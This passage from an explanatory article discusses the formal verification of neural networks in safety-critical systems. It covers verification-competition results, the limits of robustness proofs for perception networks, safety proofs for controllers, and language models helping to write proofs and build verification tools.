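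Rounding causes a subtler problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic while the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers. On 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, the winner reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while two other tools each found 17 counterexamples. At least one property therefore counted as both proved and refuted, without a penalty for any tool, probably because the rules give credit for a counterexample whose output misses the limit by up to 0.0001. Engineers who want to rely on such a proof in a car should leave a margin for rounding. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

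### Robust but wrong

If a network misses a woman in a dark coat in the image x₀, a proof of local robustness at x₀ shows that it also misses her in every slightly altered version of the image. The proof establishes that the network is consistent, but SMIRK also needs it to be correct. The main objection to verifying perception networks is that nobody can state "brakes for pedestrians" as a condition on pixel values.

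Even where the network is right, the proof covers very little of what a car will see. A change of one brightness step is practically invisible. If the woman turns, walks on or puts on a white coat, many pixels change by tens of steps, and the proof no longer applies. One benchmark in the competition replaces brightness changes with camera movements. The winner settled 99 of the benchmark's 100 problems, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, while a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres between two of SMIRK's images.

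A proof about a trained network also leaves out how the network was developed. For example, it doesn't show whether the training images included enough people in dark coats. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, reviewed 217 papers and concluded that the specification of a learned component has to cover its data and its learning process.

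Some researchers try to avoid defining inputs in pixels by putting an image generator in front of the network. In one benchmark, the generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, then draws a camera image of a car at that distance. The network then estimates the distance from the image. Verification tools have to prove or refute that the estimate stays close to the requested distance for every input in a small range. The winning tool proved 8 of the 21 cases and refuted 12.

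This is much closer to a requirement an engineer would write. But the generator is a learned component, and the proof covers only the images it can produce. If it renders dusk inaccurately, a proof about its dusk scenes provides little evidence of how the system will behave at real dusk.

### Properties that engineers can state

Proofs can be directly useful for the many learned components that don't process images. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts, to give researchers a realistic aviation case. These networks have 400 to 800 inputs. One property to verify is that the estimate moves in the right direction when readings change, so that a more worn part isn't given a longer remaining life.

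The battery network that Skoglund and colleagues tested has 900, so a similar proof may be feasible, depending on the network's design. Engineers could try to prove, for example, that a higher voltage never lowers the estimated charge when the other readings stay the same.

When a network controls a machine, engineers can sometimes prove that the machine stays safe for as long as it runs. They define a set of safe states and prove that one step from any state in the set always leads to a state in the set, so a machine that starts there never leaves. One benchmark contains 12 such problems, with two to six state variables. The winner proved six and refuted six.

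The same reasoning can work for a car with a camera if engineers assume a limit on the perception error. Suppose a car approaches a standing pedestrian at 60 km/h and needs 19.8 metres to stop. It estimates the distance ten times a second, with an error of at most 2 metres, and the controller brakes when the estimate is 24 metres or less. If the controller has not braked, the last estimate was above 24 metres, so the true distance was above 22. The car travels 1.7 metres before the next image, which leaves more than 20.3 metres, enough to stop. To allow for missed detections, engineers can make the car brake 1.7 metres earlier for each consecutive image in which the system might miss the pedestrian. Allowing for five such images means braking at about 32 metres.

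The assumption about perception still needs evidence. But from the proof, testers know to count the encounters in which the network misjudges the distance by more than 2 metres or misses the pedestrian more than five times in a row. Without the proof, they would have to guess which perception errors are dangerous.

Engineers can also verify the component that checks the network instead of the network itself. *Certified Control* did this for a monitor that checks laser readings for gaps. BMW's voting software and a steering cap should be even easier to verify, since both are short conventional programs. Such a proof shows that the checker enforces its rule, but not that the rule is adequate.

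### Cheaper proofs and wrong specifications

Proofs about conventional software have taken a lot of work because specialists wrote much of them by hand. The proof work specific to seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 9,000 lines of code, took 11 person-years by its developers' estimate, about five times the effort of designing and writing the kernel.

Language models can now write such proofs, and safety engineers have less reason to distrust a model's proof than its hazard analysis. A proof checker, a comparatively small program, examines every step and rejects the proof if any step is wrong, whether a person or a model wrote it. No program can check a hazard list for missing hazards in the same way.

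AI has also made verification tools easier to build. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. Bak has worked on neural-network verification for years and helps to run the competition, so a carmaker's engineers might not do as well.

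In the survey by Garavel and colleagues, lack of training and the steep learning curve ranked near the top of the obstacles to using formal methods in industry, well above cost. A model that writes the proofs could reduce both of these top obstacles. An engineer would still have to understand the specification, but that is easier than constructing the proof.

Respondents to Gleirscher and Marmsoler's survey rated scalability the toughest obstacle, and for neural networks cheaper labour alone would not remove it. The tools in the competition already run without human help, and they fail because the number of cases grows as 2ⁿ. AI may still find better algorithms.

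Making proofs easier to produce also doesn't correct a wrong specification. If Uber's engineers had made their one-second braking delay a formal requirement, a model could have proved that the software obeyed it, and the test car in Tempe would still have delayed braking.

Attempting a proof exposes some mistakes. Imrie and colleagues printed requirements with the outcomes swapped, an error that anyone trying to prove them would soon have noticed. Three-quarters of the experts in the 2020 survey counted capturing and formalising requirements among the most useful applications of formal methods. An engineer who has to write down exactly when a brake controller may delay braking might well see that a one-second delay is too long. But the engineer would still have no complete requirement to formalise for the pedestrian detector.
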